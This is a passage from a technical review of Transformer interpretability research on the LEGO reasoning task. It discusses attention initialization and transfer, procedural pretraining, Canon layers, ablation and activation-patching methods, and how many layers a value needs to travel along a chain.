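The formula did as well as the attention weights of a pretrained network. But gains were smaller on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, ranging from 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the training recipe.

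The benefit was slight on text, where perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles fell from 28.87 to 28.21. The diagonals in pretrained GPT-2 often had the opposite signs from those in the vision models, and Trockman and Kolter suspect that a formula designed for language would work better. A starting pattern that suits one kind of data may not suit another, so the large effect on LEGO is weak evidence of how much the same two patterns would help elsewhere.

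The approach also works for Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence into a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports that structured starting weights in one of eight layers made Mamba learn recall tasks faster and generalise better. The structured layer behaved much like an attention layer, which suits recall tasks because they require looking up something earlier in the input.

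### Copying attention maps from a pretrained network

According to the hypothesis about BERT, much of the value of pretraining comes from where the heads attend. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested this idea more directly on images in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. They took a network pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images and transferred only its attention maps to a new network with random weights, which had to learn everything else from scratch.

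They compared four ways of training the same architecture on ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From random weights | 83.0% |
| With attention maps copied from the pretrained network | 85.1% |
| With an extra loss for matching the pretrained attention maps | 85.7% |
| From all the pretrained weights | 85.7% |

The extra loss is like the mimicking loss, but its target is a real attention map for each image rather than a simple handwritten pattern. With this loss, attention maps alone gave the full benefit of pretraining. This supports the LEGO hypothesis in principle, but Li and colleagues found that attention transfer did worse than using all the pretrained weights when test images differed from the training images. On LEGO, pretraining matters most for this kind of change, when the model is tested on variables further along the chain than the supervised ones.

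Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment more broadly, with 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. Transferring attention helped seven families and hurt the other four. In the worst case, accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower than without transfer.

Attention transfer failed for the four families because they had components that the new network lacked, such as an extra scaling step after each block. When Qin and colleagues added these components with random weights, transfer worked for all four, although the components did not help a network trained without transfer. An attention pattern therefore helps only if the rest of the network can use it. The mimicked and pretrained BERT models avoid this problem because they have the same architecture.

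Qin and colleagues also started networks with only some of the pretrained weights. One network, DeiT-S, reached 66.0% accuracy from random weights, 71.7% with pretrained attention weights and 77.7% with pretrained feed-forward weights. In two networks from families where attention transfer failed, pretrained feed-forward weights also improved accuracy, but pretrained attention weights reduced it.

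This is a serious reason to doubt that attention patterns explain the whole benefit of pretraining in general. Nobody has made the same comparison for BERT on LEGO. BERT's feed-forward layers could also contribute, for example by making it easier to combine an operation with a value.

### Training on formal languages and simple algorithms

Mimicking prescribes the attention pattern. A less direct approach is to first train the network on artificial sequences with a known structure and let it find a useful pattern itself. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained GPT-2-sized networks on sequences that followed a single structural principle, then measured how well they learned English, Japanese and Basque.

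*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared several such languages as preparation for English text. Three consist of brackets. In the most successful one, k-Shuffle Dyck, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, but pairs of different types may cross, as in `([{])}`. A fourth consists of repeated sequences, such as `123123`.

After training on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, a language model with one billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on English as an ordinary model, which needed 1.63 billion tokens of English. Longer training on brackets eventually did more harm than good.

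Hu and colleagues used better controls than those for mimicking. They found that training on random strings made the model worse than no preparation, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. They also generated sequences with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples as the bracket language, but without the rule that each bracket must have a partner. These sequences were less useful than the bracket language.

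The repeating sequences did not help at any training length. To predict the second half of such a sequence, a model can find the current symbol's earlier occurrence and copy what came next, which requires association. Hu and colleagues did not examine which attention patterns the models learned from these sequences, but if the models did form association heads, those heads were not enough to speed up the learning of English. That would fit the weak performance of LEGO v0 on text.

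They did test whether the model still used its early heads after learning English. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket language. After training on English, they kept those heads and replaced the output of each other head with its average. The model did better than when they kept the other half or a random half, though worse than with all its heads. This test addresses the question that mimicking leaves open, but it used a different task and didn't identify what each head does.

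### Which weights carry the benefit

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on data generated by simple algorithms, then transferred all or only some of the trained weights. In one test task, which resembles association in LEGO, the input lists 30 marker-value pairs and then repeats one marker, and the model has to give that marker's value. Another task is adding two ten-digit numbers whose digits are in reverse order.

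The table shows the accuracy of small networks pretrained either to remove duplicates from a sequence or to predict the next state of a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes by a fixed local rule.

| Preparation | Weights transferred | Recall | Reversed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 11.3% | 76.4% |
| Removing duplicates | all | 18.9% | 44.6% |
| Removing duplicates | attention only | 88.9% | 54.4% |
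| Cellular automaton | all | 10.5% | 91.0% |
| Cellular automaton | feed-forward only | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Both | attention from duplicates, feed-forward from automaton | 94.4% | 82.9% |

Removing duplicates requires checking whether a symbol has occurred before, so it probably trains attention to match symbols, which the recall task also needs. The attention weights alone raised recall accuracy from 11% to 89%, but adding the feed-forward weights from the same preparation cancelled most of the benefit. A network can thus learn a reusable attention pattern along with other things that interfere with the next task. Similarly, mimicking may have beaten pretraining on Task 2 because it gives the network the patterns without whatever else BERT learned from text.

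The same attention weights made reversed addition worse, so they are not a better starting point for every task. An earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), also found that attention layers carried the benefit most consistently and that reversed addition was the exception.

Jiang and colleagues tested two of the simpler possible explanations for why mimicking helps. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their scale but destroys their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply. They also trained networks with a penalty that concentrated attention without specifying where, but this did not reproduce the benefit, so the precise pattern mattered on these tasks.

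*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) reports contrary evidence. Its experiments included networks that started from random weights with the same average and spread as those of a network pretrained on synthetic data. On two language tasks, this start alone gave more than 70% of the benefit of the synthetic pretraining, and on average 39% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. The scale of the starting weights may matter more for these tasks than for retrieving a value from a list. LEGO is more like the retrieval task, but random networks had difficulty fitting Task 2, which suggests that scale could play a role in LEGO too.

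Jiang and colleagues found that adding a small amount of algorithmic data let larger models reach the same loss with 55% of the natural-language text, 67% of the documented code or 86% of the mathematics exercises they would otherwise need.

Transferring only the attention weights worked best for code without comments, while transferring only the feed-forward weights worked best for natural language and reduced the text required further, from 55% to 42%. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the attention weights also retained most of the benefit for predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. An explanation based on attention patterns therefore seems more plausible for LEGO, code and molecules than for natural language.

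### Adding local layers to language models

LEGO v1 uses convolutions to relieve attention of its short-range work. Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced, follow a similar idea but leave all the attention heads in place. They add a weighted sum of the current token's vector and the three before it:

```
h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3}
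```

Here h_t is the vector at position t, and ⊙ multiplies each number in a vector by its own weight. The model can apply this sum before or inside the attention block, and before or inside the feed-forward block.

Allen-Zhu reports that reasoning depth improved by 200–400% on a task where the model had to follow a chain of links without writing down intermediate results. Even a random weighted average of neighbouring tokens was highly effective. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the exact shape of the manipulation pattern made little difference to how well mimicking worked. In both cases, the network seems to need some way of mixing neighbouring tokens, though it can learn to use almost any method.

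In language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, variation between runs mostly hid the benefit. In a larger study, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. Models with Canon layers beat matched models without them in all eight comparisons on a set of standard benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about 30% fewer tokens. The Canon layers increased the number of parameters by at most 0.15%.

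These models also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, because Canon layers partly replace it. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

Local mixing did not replace the ability to find information further away in a text. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to several architectures that use a fixed-size memory instead of ordinary attention. Some matched or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks, but none could reliably find a person's birth year in a text of 500 tokens. LEGO v0, which had no learned attention, also did badly on a test that requires finding an answer in a passage.

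Even the Transformers with Canon layers struggled to combine two such steps. One test gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33.3%. The Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50% when the input contained nothing else, but they lost most of that advantage over guessing when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

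## What do removing heads and swapping their outputs show?

Mimicking tests whether the two attention patterns help a network learn LEGO, but not whether a trained network uses them to work out its answers. Testing that requires changing a head in the trained network, by ablation or patching, and seeing which answers change. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiments in the main text or appendices. Their evidence comes from attention maps, linear classifiers that read the variables' values from each layer, and mimicking.

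### Ways to remove a head

Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures what the network loses. Because every head adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can replace that output and leave the weights alone. The methods differ in the replacement:

```
zero ablation:        output ← 0
mean ablation:        output ← average output over many inputs
resample ablation:    output ← output on another input, drawn at random
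activation patching:  output ← output on another input, chosen for one difference
```

Suppose a head copies the value of `a` to position 4 in the running example. Zero ablation removes the value, but it also removes anything the head adds regardless of the input. Later layers may depend on this constant part, so the network can make errors even if its answer doesn't depend on the copied value. BERT's layer normalisation also rescales what remains at that position.

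Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many sentences, which keeps only the part that is constant across them. In Task 1, a variable is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the average contains no information about the variable's value in the current sentence. Resample ablation replaces the output with one the head produces on a different sentence, so the copied value is right half the time by chance.

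These methods can give different results for the same head. Suppose the network scores the right value 6 points above the wrong one, and this lead depends entirely on the head. Mean ablation reduces the lead to zero, so accuracy falls to 50% and the cross-entropy loss rises to ln 2, or 0.69. Resample ablation leaves a lead of 6 in half the sentences and −6 in the other half. Accuracy is again 50%, but the average loss is about 3.0 because the network gives the wrong value a high probability half the time. A loss increase is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which replacement was used.

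ALBERT's layers share their weights, so each head acts twelve times. Removing a head from all layers shows whether the network needs it at all, while removing it from one layer shows whether the network needs it at that point in the calculation.

### A patching test on the running example

Activation patching can follow a value through the network. The test below is an illustration, not a published experiment. It uses two sentences that differ only at position 18:

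`b=-a; d=-c; c=+b; a=+1;`

`b=-a; d=-c; c=+b; a=-1;`

Changing this one symbol flips every answer, so the values of `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` go from 1, −1, −1 and 1 to −1, 1, 1 and −1. Both sentences are ordinary inputs because the data generator also randomizes the sign in the root clause.

The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and record the output of every head at every position.
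2. Run it on the changed sentence and check that all four answers flip.
3. Run it on the changed sentence again, but replace one head's output at one position with the recorded output.
4. See which answers return to their original values.

If the network solves the chain step by step and a single head makes each transfer, the results should look like this:

| Transfer | Kind of head | Position of the restored output | Answers that return |
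|---|---|---|---|
| From `1` to `a` | manipulation | 16 | a, b, c, d |
| From `a` to the other `a` | association | 4 | b, c, d |
| From `a` to `b` | manipulation | 1 | b, c, d |
| From `b` to the other `b` | association | 14 | c, d |
| From `b` to `c` | manipulation | 11 | c, d |
| From `c` to the other `c` | association | 9 | d |
| From `c` to `d` | manipulation | 6 | d |

Restoring an association head's output at position 4 leaves the answer for `a` at −1, because the network reads that answer at position 16. The answers for `b`, `c` and `d` all depend on the value at position 4, so the patch restores them. Restoring a manipulation head's output at position 1 affects the same three answers, so the answers alone don't distinguish the two kinds of head. The test also has to record the position where each patch works.

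The test also distinguishes a head that moves the value from one that only attends to the right position. If a head at position 4 attends to position 16 before the value has arrived there, it copies the same vector in both runs, so restoring its output changes nothing.

Patching doesn't show whether the head found position 16 by its letter or its distance, so the test also needs sentences with the clauses in other orders.

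A recovery score shows how much of an answer returns. If m is the network's score for 1 minus its score for −1, then

```
recovery = (m_patched − m_changed) / (m_original − m_changed)
```

A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means it had no effect. For `b`, m might be −6 in the original run and 6 in the changed run. If two heads each supply half of the value at position 4, restoring one makes their contributions cancel, so m is 0 and the recovery is 0.5.

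Path patching tests whether the value goes from one head to another. To test the path from the association head at position 4 to a later manipulation head at position 1, a researcher runs the changed sentence and gives the manipulation head the input it would receive if only the association head's output had been restored. All other components still receive the association head's changed output. The researcher then inserts the manipulation head's resulting output into a final run and reads the answer for `b`.

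If `b` returns to −1, the value can take this path. If `b` returns to −1 only when all later components receive the restored output, the value must also pass through another component. That component could be the feed-forward network at position 4, which might convert the value into a form the manipulation head can use.

### Constraint heads in a Sudoku network

Studies of other tasks have tested individual heads this way. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it solved 97.5% of the test puzzles. Many heads in its middle layers attended mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes, or to groups of three.

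The researchers used direct logit attribution to find out what these heads contribute. This method multiplies a head's output by the network's final matrix, which turns vectors into scores (logits) for possible moves. The heads lowered the scores of digits already present in their region and raised those of missing digits, as the rules of Sudoku require.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then mean-ablated three of the heads, using averages over 1,280 puzzles. They measured the scores of illegal moves, which repeat a digit already in the region, and used a region of the same type elsewhere on the board as a control.

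| Head's region | Change in illegal-move scores there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

An increase of 1.69 multiplies a move's odds by about 5.4. The control makes general damage an unlikely explanation, because such damage should have raised the scores of illegal moves elsewhere too. But the experiment measured scores rather than moves, so it doesn't show whether the network would make illegal moves without one of these heads.

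Direct logit attribution measures only what a head itself adds to the final scores, while ablation also includes how removing the head changes what later layers add. Both methods show an effect in the same direction here, so the later layers didn't cancel it.

On LEGO, direct logit attribution would miss most of what association heads do. The network gives its answers only at the first token of each clause, but a useful association head writes the value at the fourth token. The head's output there has no direct effect on any answer, so its attribution is zero even if every later answer depends on it. Finding such a head requires ablation or patching.

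Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited specific information in the residual stream instead of patching whole heads. Linear classifiers had identified directions that encode whether a row, column or box contains a given digit. In each of 300 puzzle states, they took the network's highest-scoring move and changed the activations along the three relevant directions to indicate that the digit was already in that row, column and box. When they did this after layer 4, the move's average score fell by about 25 from 16.8, and a different move scored highest in more than 99% of cases. The LEGO equivalent would be to flip only the activation along the direction that encodes a variable's value, leaving its letter and position unchanged.

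The network's final decision also depends on its feed-forward layers. When two cells each had only one possible digit, the researchers ablated the neurons that responded to one of the cells. The correct move in that cell lost 11.4 points, while the correct move in the other cell gained 0.7.

### Ablation before, during and after learning

Ablating the same heads at different stages of training can show when a network begins to rely on them. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), Sahasrabudhe trained a network with four layers and four heads per layer on a lookup task. Each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct.

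The network first learned to narrow the choice to the K possible answers but ignored the selector. Its loss stayed at log K, the expected loss from guessing evenly among them, and later fell rapidly to almost zero. To detect when the selector started to matter, Sahasrabudhe swapped selectors between examples. On average, the swaps began to affect the output about halfway through the wait for the loss to fall.

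Sahasrabudhe zero-ablated each of the 16 heads before, during and after the transition. The table gives the resulting increases in loss for K=20, where log K is 3.00:

| Stage | Most important head | Other first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.02 | 0.015 or less |
| During | 1.72 | 1.03–1.07 |
| After | 3.69 | 3.28–3.61 |

The same first-layer head ranked highest at every stage, and Sahasrabudhe concludes that it was the first to specialise in routing the selector. With K=10, however, its lead during the transition was small, at 1.41 compared with 1.27 to 1.30 for the other heads in its layer. The experiments mostly used one random initialisation, so the ranking could easily differ in another run.

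After the transition, removing any first-layer head raised the loss by more than 3.00. If the network had only lost access to the selector, it could have returned to guessing among the 20 candidates, an increase of 3.00. It must therefore have lost something else, or setting the head's output to zero must have disrupted the later layers. Sahasrabudhe attributes the large effects to the first layer's role in reading the input, but warns that zero ablation gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. Mean ablation would be a better test.

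Even before the transition, when the effects were small, the network needed attention to narrow the choice to the right candidates, because attention brings information about the string to the output position. If the network had already reached its plateau when the effects were small, several heads were probably carrying the same information, so none was necessary on its own.

### Path patching in a particle-physics network

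In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) looked for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behaviour. Their network classifies jets, narrow sprays of particles from collisions, as produced either by top quarks or by lighter quarks and gluons. They analysed 16 heads in four layers.

The researchers first ranked the heads by zero ablation in five separately trained networks. The same six heads ranked highest in all five, though their order varied. With the other ten heads switched off, these six reached an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random top-quark jet above a random other jet, so guessing gives 0.5.

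Rai and Ganguly describe this as 97.3% of full performance, but guessing would score 51% on that scale. The six heads retain about 94% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Performance fell less on jets with few particles (AUC from 0.997 to 0.991) than on jets with many (from 0.943 to 0.873).

To find out how the heads work together, Rai and Ganguly replaced each jet's particles with those of another jet, then patched in the original output of one head at a time. They call the result a direct effect, though it includes effects that pass through later heads. One first-layer head had a recovery score of 4.25, a last-layer head had 0.71, and the other four had negative scores, from −1.13 to −2.95. Based on these scores, path patching and a comparison of the heads' outputs, they describe two source heads, three relays and a final readout head.

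These scores are hard to interpret because the replacement hardly changed the network's average output. The average difference between the two classes' scores was 0.021 on original jets and 0.089 on altered ones, so the recovery formula divides by the gap between them, which is only −0.068. A recovery of 4.25 therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.29. By the first of the network's two final blocks, the averages for the two kinds of jet are about 6 points apart.

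All six scores kept the same sign under a second method of altering the jets, which makes the pattern more credible. A third method, adding random noise, did not work. Even the lowest noise level pushed the network strongly towards one class, probably because the jets no longer resembled the training data. The LEGO test above avoids both problems because the changed sentence is an ordinary input and flips every answer.

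For path patching, Rai and Ganguly restored one head's original output and measured how much a later head's output changed. The main source head changed the outputs of its four targets by 1.19 to 1.45, the second source head by 0.85 to 0.90, and the relays changed the readout head's output by 0.68 to 0.75. The uncertainty ranges of the three groups did not overlap. These results show that the heads are connected, but they don't establish that the connection carries the answer, because a later head's output could change a lot in ways that don't affect the classification.

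The researchers also added the six heads one at a time. The main source head alone reached an AUC of 0.868. The fourth head added raised the AUC by less than 0.004, while the fifth raised it by 0.038. This shows how performance builds up in one particular order, but a circuit is minimal only if leaving out any one head makes the network do worse. Rai and Ganguly say they did not run a true test of minimality.

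Comparing the chosen circuit with random sets of six heads is more informative. The average AUC across 200 random sets was 0.869, but eight of them did at least as well as the chosen circuit. There are 8,008 possible sets of six, so if the sample is representative, about 320 of them perform this well.

### When removing one head is misleading

A head can matter even if the network still answers correctly without it. If two heads both copy the value of `a` to position 4, removing either one leaves the other copy, so the value is weaker but still has the right sign. Activation patching is more sensitive in this case because it makes the two copies conflict.

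Later heads can also compensate for an ablated head, because the ablation changes their input and therefore what they do. This differs from redundancy, where a copy already exists before the ablation. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier found signs of this compensation. To test for it in LEGO, researchers could ablate a head twice, once normally and once with all later heads held at their original outputs. A larger effect in the second case would suggest compensation. However, holding those outputs fixed also stops later heads from passing on the ablation's effects, so the comparison is most useful for a head that writes directly to the position where the network gives an answer.

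Removing heads in groups helps show how they are related. If two heads work in sequence and the task needs both steps, removing either one eliminates all of the performance, and so does removing both. If each head is enough by itself, removing either one has no effect, but removing both eliminates all of the performance. The effect of removing both heads is therefore smaller than the sum of the individual effects in the first case and larger in the second.

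Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed larger groups from several language models. The groups came from the models' weights, not from their behaviour. For each pair of heads, Wang measured how strongly the directions that the earlier head writes overlap with those that the later head reads:

```
C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)
```

W is the earlier head's output-value product, R is the later head's query-key or output-value product, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If the two heads had random orientations, C² would average 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, so C would typically be around 0.04 when d is 768.

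Trained heads differ from chance so often that comparing them with chance cannot identify unusual pairs. Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same type that were the same number of layers apart. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five groups.

One group of 30 contained all five of the clearest induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To test copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repetition. The gain is the difference in average loss between the two halves. The table shows how much of this gain mean ablation destroyed, with the median of five random sets of heads as a control:

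| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group | Random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the repeated tokens worse than those in the first half. In GPT-2 large, the group contains only four of the five induction heads.

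Removing only a few heads can be misleading. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads that most clearly perform induction eliminated less than 5% of the gain, which could suggest that they hardly matter or that others can replace them. Removing the whole group eliminated 93.4%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers eliminated only 2%.

In GPT-Neo, removing the group destroyed all of the gain. As a control, removing random sets of 32 heads destroyed 97.1% of it, even though these sets shared only two heads with the group. The GPT-Neo results therefore provide no evidence that the group is special.

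Wang explains the large effect of whole groups by redundancy among their members. In the smallest GPT-2, the induction heads and the rest of the group may also perform successive steps, since they destroyed 60.8% and 72.9% separately, a total of 134%, but only 94.7% together. Wang also split the group into smaller parts and reports that the whole group then destroyed far more than the sum of those parts. Both explanations can be true, because a process can have several necessary steps with more than one head available for some of them.

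Of the five groups, Wang ablated only the one whose function was already known. Removing one of the other four would have been a stricter control than removing random heads. Random heads are less likely to work together, so removing them may do less damage than removing any connected group of the same size.

Wang also tried deleting directions from the residual stream instead of removing heads. In six models, deleting two directions chosen from the weights destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying gain, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But deleting the chosen directions also damaged ordinary language prediction, raising loss on natural text by 1.6 in the smallest GPT-2 and by 8.1 to 9.7 in three Pythia models. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of 10.8. The Pythia models had therefore lost most of their ability to predict text, so they would be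 expected to stop copying too.

### More than one sufficient circuit

Finding one set of heads that produces a behaviour does not show that it is the only explanation, because other sets may produce it too. The particle-physics network, for example, has roughly 320 equally good sets, although they may overlap and some may do well for different reasons. Wang also lists non-unique circuits among the known signs of redundancy in Transformers.

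Even a strict minimality test would not solve this problem. Suppose a LEGO network has two interchangeable heads for each of the seven transfers in the running example. Choosing one head for each transfer gives 2⁷, or 128, circuits. Each solves the sentence but would fail if any of its heads were removed. A search that removes unnecessary heads one by one would find one of these circuits, and the order of removal would determine which.

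A claim about roles is easier to test than a claim about one unique set of heads. Researchers could score all heads on shuffled LEGO sentences, ablate all the association heads together, and compare the result with that of ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers. They could then repeat this for the manipulation heads. They could also test whether the roles are necessary by looking for sets of heads that solve the task without either kind. If every successful set contained a head that moves the value from one occurrence of a letter to the other, the network would need association even though no particular head was essential.

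## How does a value travel along the chain, layer by layer?

A standard LEGO chain of twelve clauses needs 23 transfers, 12 within clauses and 11 between them. Each transfer depends on the one before it, and a head can only use the output of earlier layers. A network that makes one transfer per layer therefore needs 23 layers, but BERT and ALBERT have 12. Both still learn to predict all twelve variables correctly when trained on all twelve answers. They must arrange the transfers differently or skip some of them, for example by counting minus signs.

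### Three schedules for the running example

The schedules below are constructions for the running example, `b=-a; d=-c; c=+b; a=+1;`, and their layer counts are calculations, not measurements.

The alternating schedule makes one transfer per layer. In layer 1, a manipulation head moves the `1` at position 19 to position 16, which gives a=1. In layer 2, an association head copies this value to the other `a`, at position 4. In layer 3, a manipulation head moves it to position 1, and the feed-forward network flips its sign to give b=−1. Each further variable takes two more layers. This assumes that a manipulation head can move a value three positions at once. With the five-token band from the mimicking experiments, each manipulation step would take two layers, and twelve variables would need 35 layers instead of 23.

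The name-first schedule saves time by processing all the clauses at once. In layer 1, a local head copies the operation and the right-hand symbol of every clause to the variable on its left. Position 1 then holds `b`, a minus sign and the name of its parent, `a`. Position 16 holds `a`, a plus sign and `1`, which the feed-forward network can turn into a value immediately. In layer 2, position 1 uses the name `a` to attend to position 16, where `a` is defined, then copies the value and flips it. Layer 3 does the same for `c`, and layer 4 for `d`.

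The matching head in this schedule compares a stored name with a token, so its attention map shows `b` attending to `a`. The association template would not detect this head, although it functions as an association head. The head must also distinguish the `a` at position 16 from the one at position 4, which it can do if layer 1 has recorded that an equals sign follows position 16.

In the doubling schedule, the network combines clauses before it has computed their values. Layer 1 is the same as in the name-first schedule. In layer 2, each position copies its parent's operation and the name of its parent's parent. The network gets c=−a from c=+b and b=−a, and it gets d=−b from d=−c and c=+b. The values of `a` and `b` are available after this layer, so layer 3 can resolve `c` and `d` together. After ℓ layers, a link can span 2^(ℓ−1) clauses.

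| After layer | Alternating | Name-first | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 1 | a = 1 | a = 1 |
| 2 | value of `a` reaches position 4 | b = −1 | b = −1, c = −a, d = −b |
| 3 | b = −1 | c = −1 | c = −1, d = 1 |
| 4 | value of `b` reaches position 14 | d = 1 | |
| 5 | c = −1 | | |
| 6 | value of `c` reaches position 9 | | |
| 7 | d = 1 | | |

For n variables, the three schedules take

```
alternating:   2n − 1 layers
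name-first:    n layers   (n + 1 if the root clause needs a layer of its own)
doubling:      1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers
```

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The differences grow quickly with the length of the chain:

| Variables | Alternating | Name-first | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 23 | 12 or 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 39 | 20 or 21 | 6 |

For doubling, the feed-forward layers must combine two operations instead of an operation and a value. This requires no more memorisation, because both LEGO tasks have as many operations as values. The network can group the operations in any way as long as it keeps their order.

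### How far ALBERT and BERT extrapolate

When Zhang and colleagues supervised only variables #0 to #5, ALBERT trained from random weights reached near-perfect accuracy on #6 and #7 and had some success on #8, while BERT had only slight success on #6. ALBERT solved #6 as soon as it had fitted the supervised variables, whereas BERT's accuracy on #6 kept rising slowly after that point. We would expect this if ALBERT had learned one step of reasoning and could repeat it.

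ALBERT's result rules out a strict alternating schedule. Variable #7 is the eighth in the chain, so it would need 15 layers. The name-first schedule would resolve it in layer 8 and could reach #11 in the remaining four layers. ALBERT's accuracy dropped well before #11, so it could not indefinitely repeat whatever step it learned.

We can't infer from ALBERT's shared weights which of the two faster schedules it uses, because each consists of a single operation that a loop can repeat. One schedule fetches the parent's value at each step, and the other replaces a link with a longer one.

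### What the layer probes show

To see when each value becomes available, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each layer of the trained networks. Each probe predicted a variable's value from the vector at that variable's position, with the network's weights frozen. A new variable should become readable every two layers under the alternating schedule and every layer under the name-first schedule. Under doubling, the number of readable variables should go from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 12.

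Values became readable more evenly along the chain in ALBERT than in BERT, although the relation was not perfectly linear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ALBERT is biased towards learning a loop. They judged the pattern from a heat map and reported no rate, so we cannot tell from the probes whether a variable took one layer or two.

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) makes this point and therefore combines probes with activation patching. In LEGO, for example, a probe might read the value of `b` at position 1 while later layers use a copy stored elsewhere.

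A failed probe is just as ambiguous. Suppose position 1 holds the minus sign and the value of `a`, but the feed-forward network has not multiplied them yet. These two determine `b`, but a linear probe for `b` can still fail because it cannot multiply them.

Value probes would also miss much of what a doubling network computes. After layer 2, the network has reduced `c` to −a, but a probe for the value of `c` would still perform at chance. A probe for whether `c` and `a` have equal or opposite values would detect the link. BERT's less even pattern could therefore come from combined links, a shortcut, or values that a linear probe cannot decode.

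### Random depth and a thinner BERT

If each pass through ALBERT's shared layer resolves one more variable, further passes should not change the values already resolved. The answers should then be readable after any number of passes long enough for the chain. To encourage this, Zhang and colleagues drew the number of layers at random between 6 and 12 for each training batch and used all 12 in testing. ALBERT extrapolated clearly further with this training.

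For six supervised variables, the name-first schedule needs exactly six layers and the alternating schedule would need 11, so the shallowest batches penalise a slow solution. But the improvement in the answers at 12 layers does not show which solution the network adopted, and random depth may also have helped by reducing overfitting.

ALBERT's advantage might also come from having far fewer parameters than BERT. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a "thin" BERT with 96 numbers per vector instead of 768, which gave it about as many parameters as ALBERT. It failed even on the supervised variables. Accuracy on #2 was still near 50% after 200 epochs.

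A small number of parameters is therefore not enough, but the thin BERT used as a control is also narrower than ALBERT, which keeps the full width of 768. If the thin BERT still had twelve heads per layer, each head had only 8 dimensions for its queries and keys instead of 64. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.35 in magnitude in 8 dimensions, compared with 0.12 in 64, so a head would match 33 symbols much less reliably. The thin BERT may have failed because its heads were too narrow, whether or not sharing weights helps.

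### Chains longer than the network is deep

Zhang and colleagues expected a natural step-by-step solution to need at least as many layers as clauses, which is the number of layers the name-first schedule needs. Two of their experiments suggest that the networks need fewer layers.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT with fewer than 12 layers on chains of twelve clauses. Deeper networks extrapolated better, and networks below some minimum depth did not even learn the supervised variables. They say this minimum grows more slowly than the length of the chain. But the experiment used only one chain length, so it can show that a certain depth is enough for twelve clauses but not how the minimum grows. At one clause per layer, six supervised variables need only six layers, so a network would have to learn them with five or fewer to contradict that schedule.

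Pretrained BERT's success on chains of 20 clauses, with answers given for only the first 14 variables, is more convincing. At one clause per layer, BERT's 12 layers would reach only variable #11, missing even two of the supervised variables. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer chains may push the network towards a more compact solution. Doubling would need only six layers, but any method that combines some clauses in advance could also fit within 12 layers.

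ALBERT's fairly even probe results don't contradict this, because they come from a different network. Pretrained BERT may solve chains of 20 clauses in another way.

### A construction with logarithmic depth

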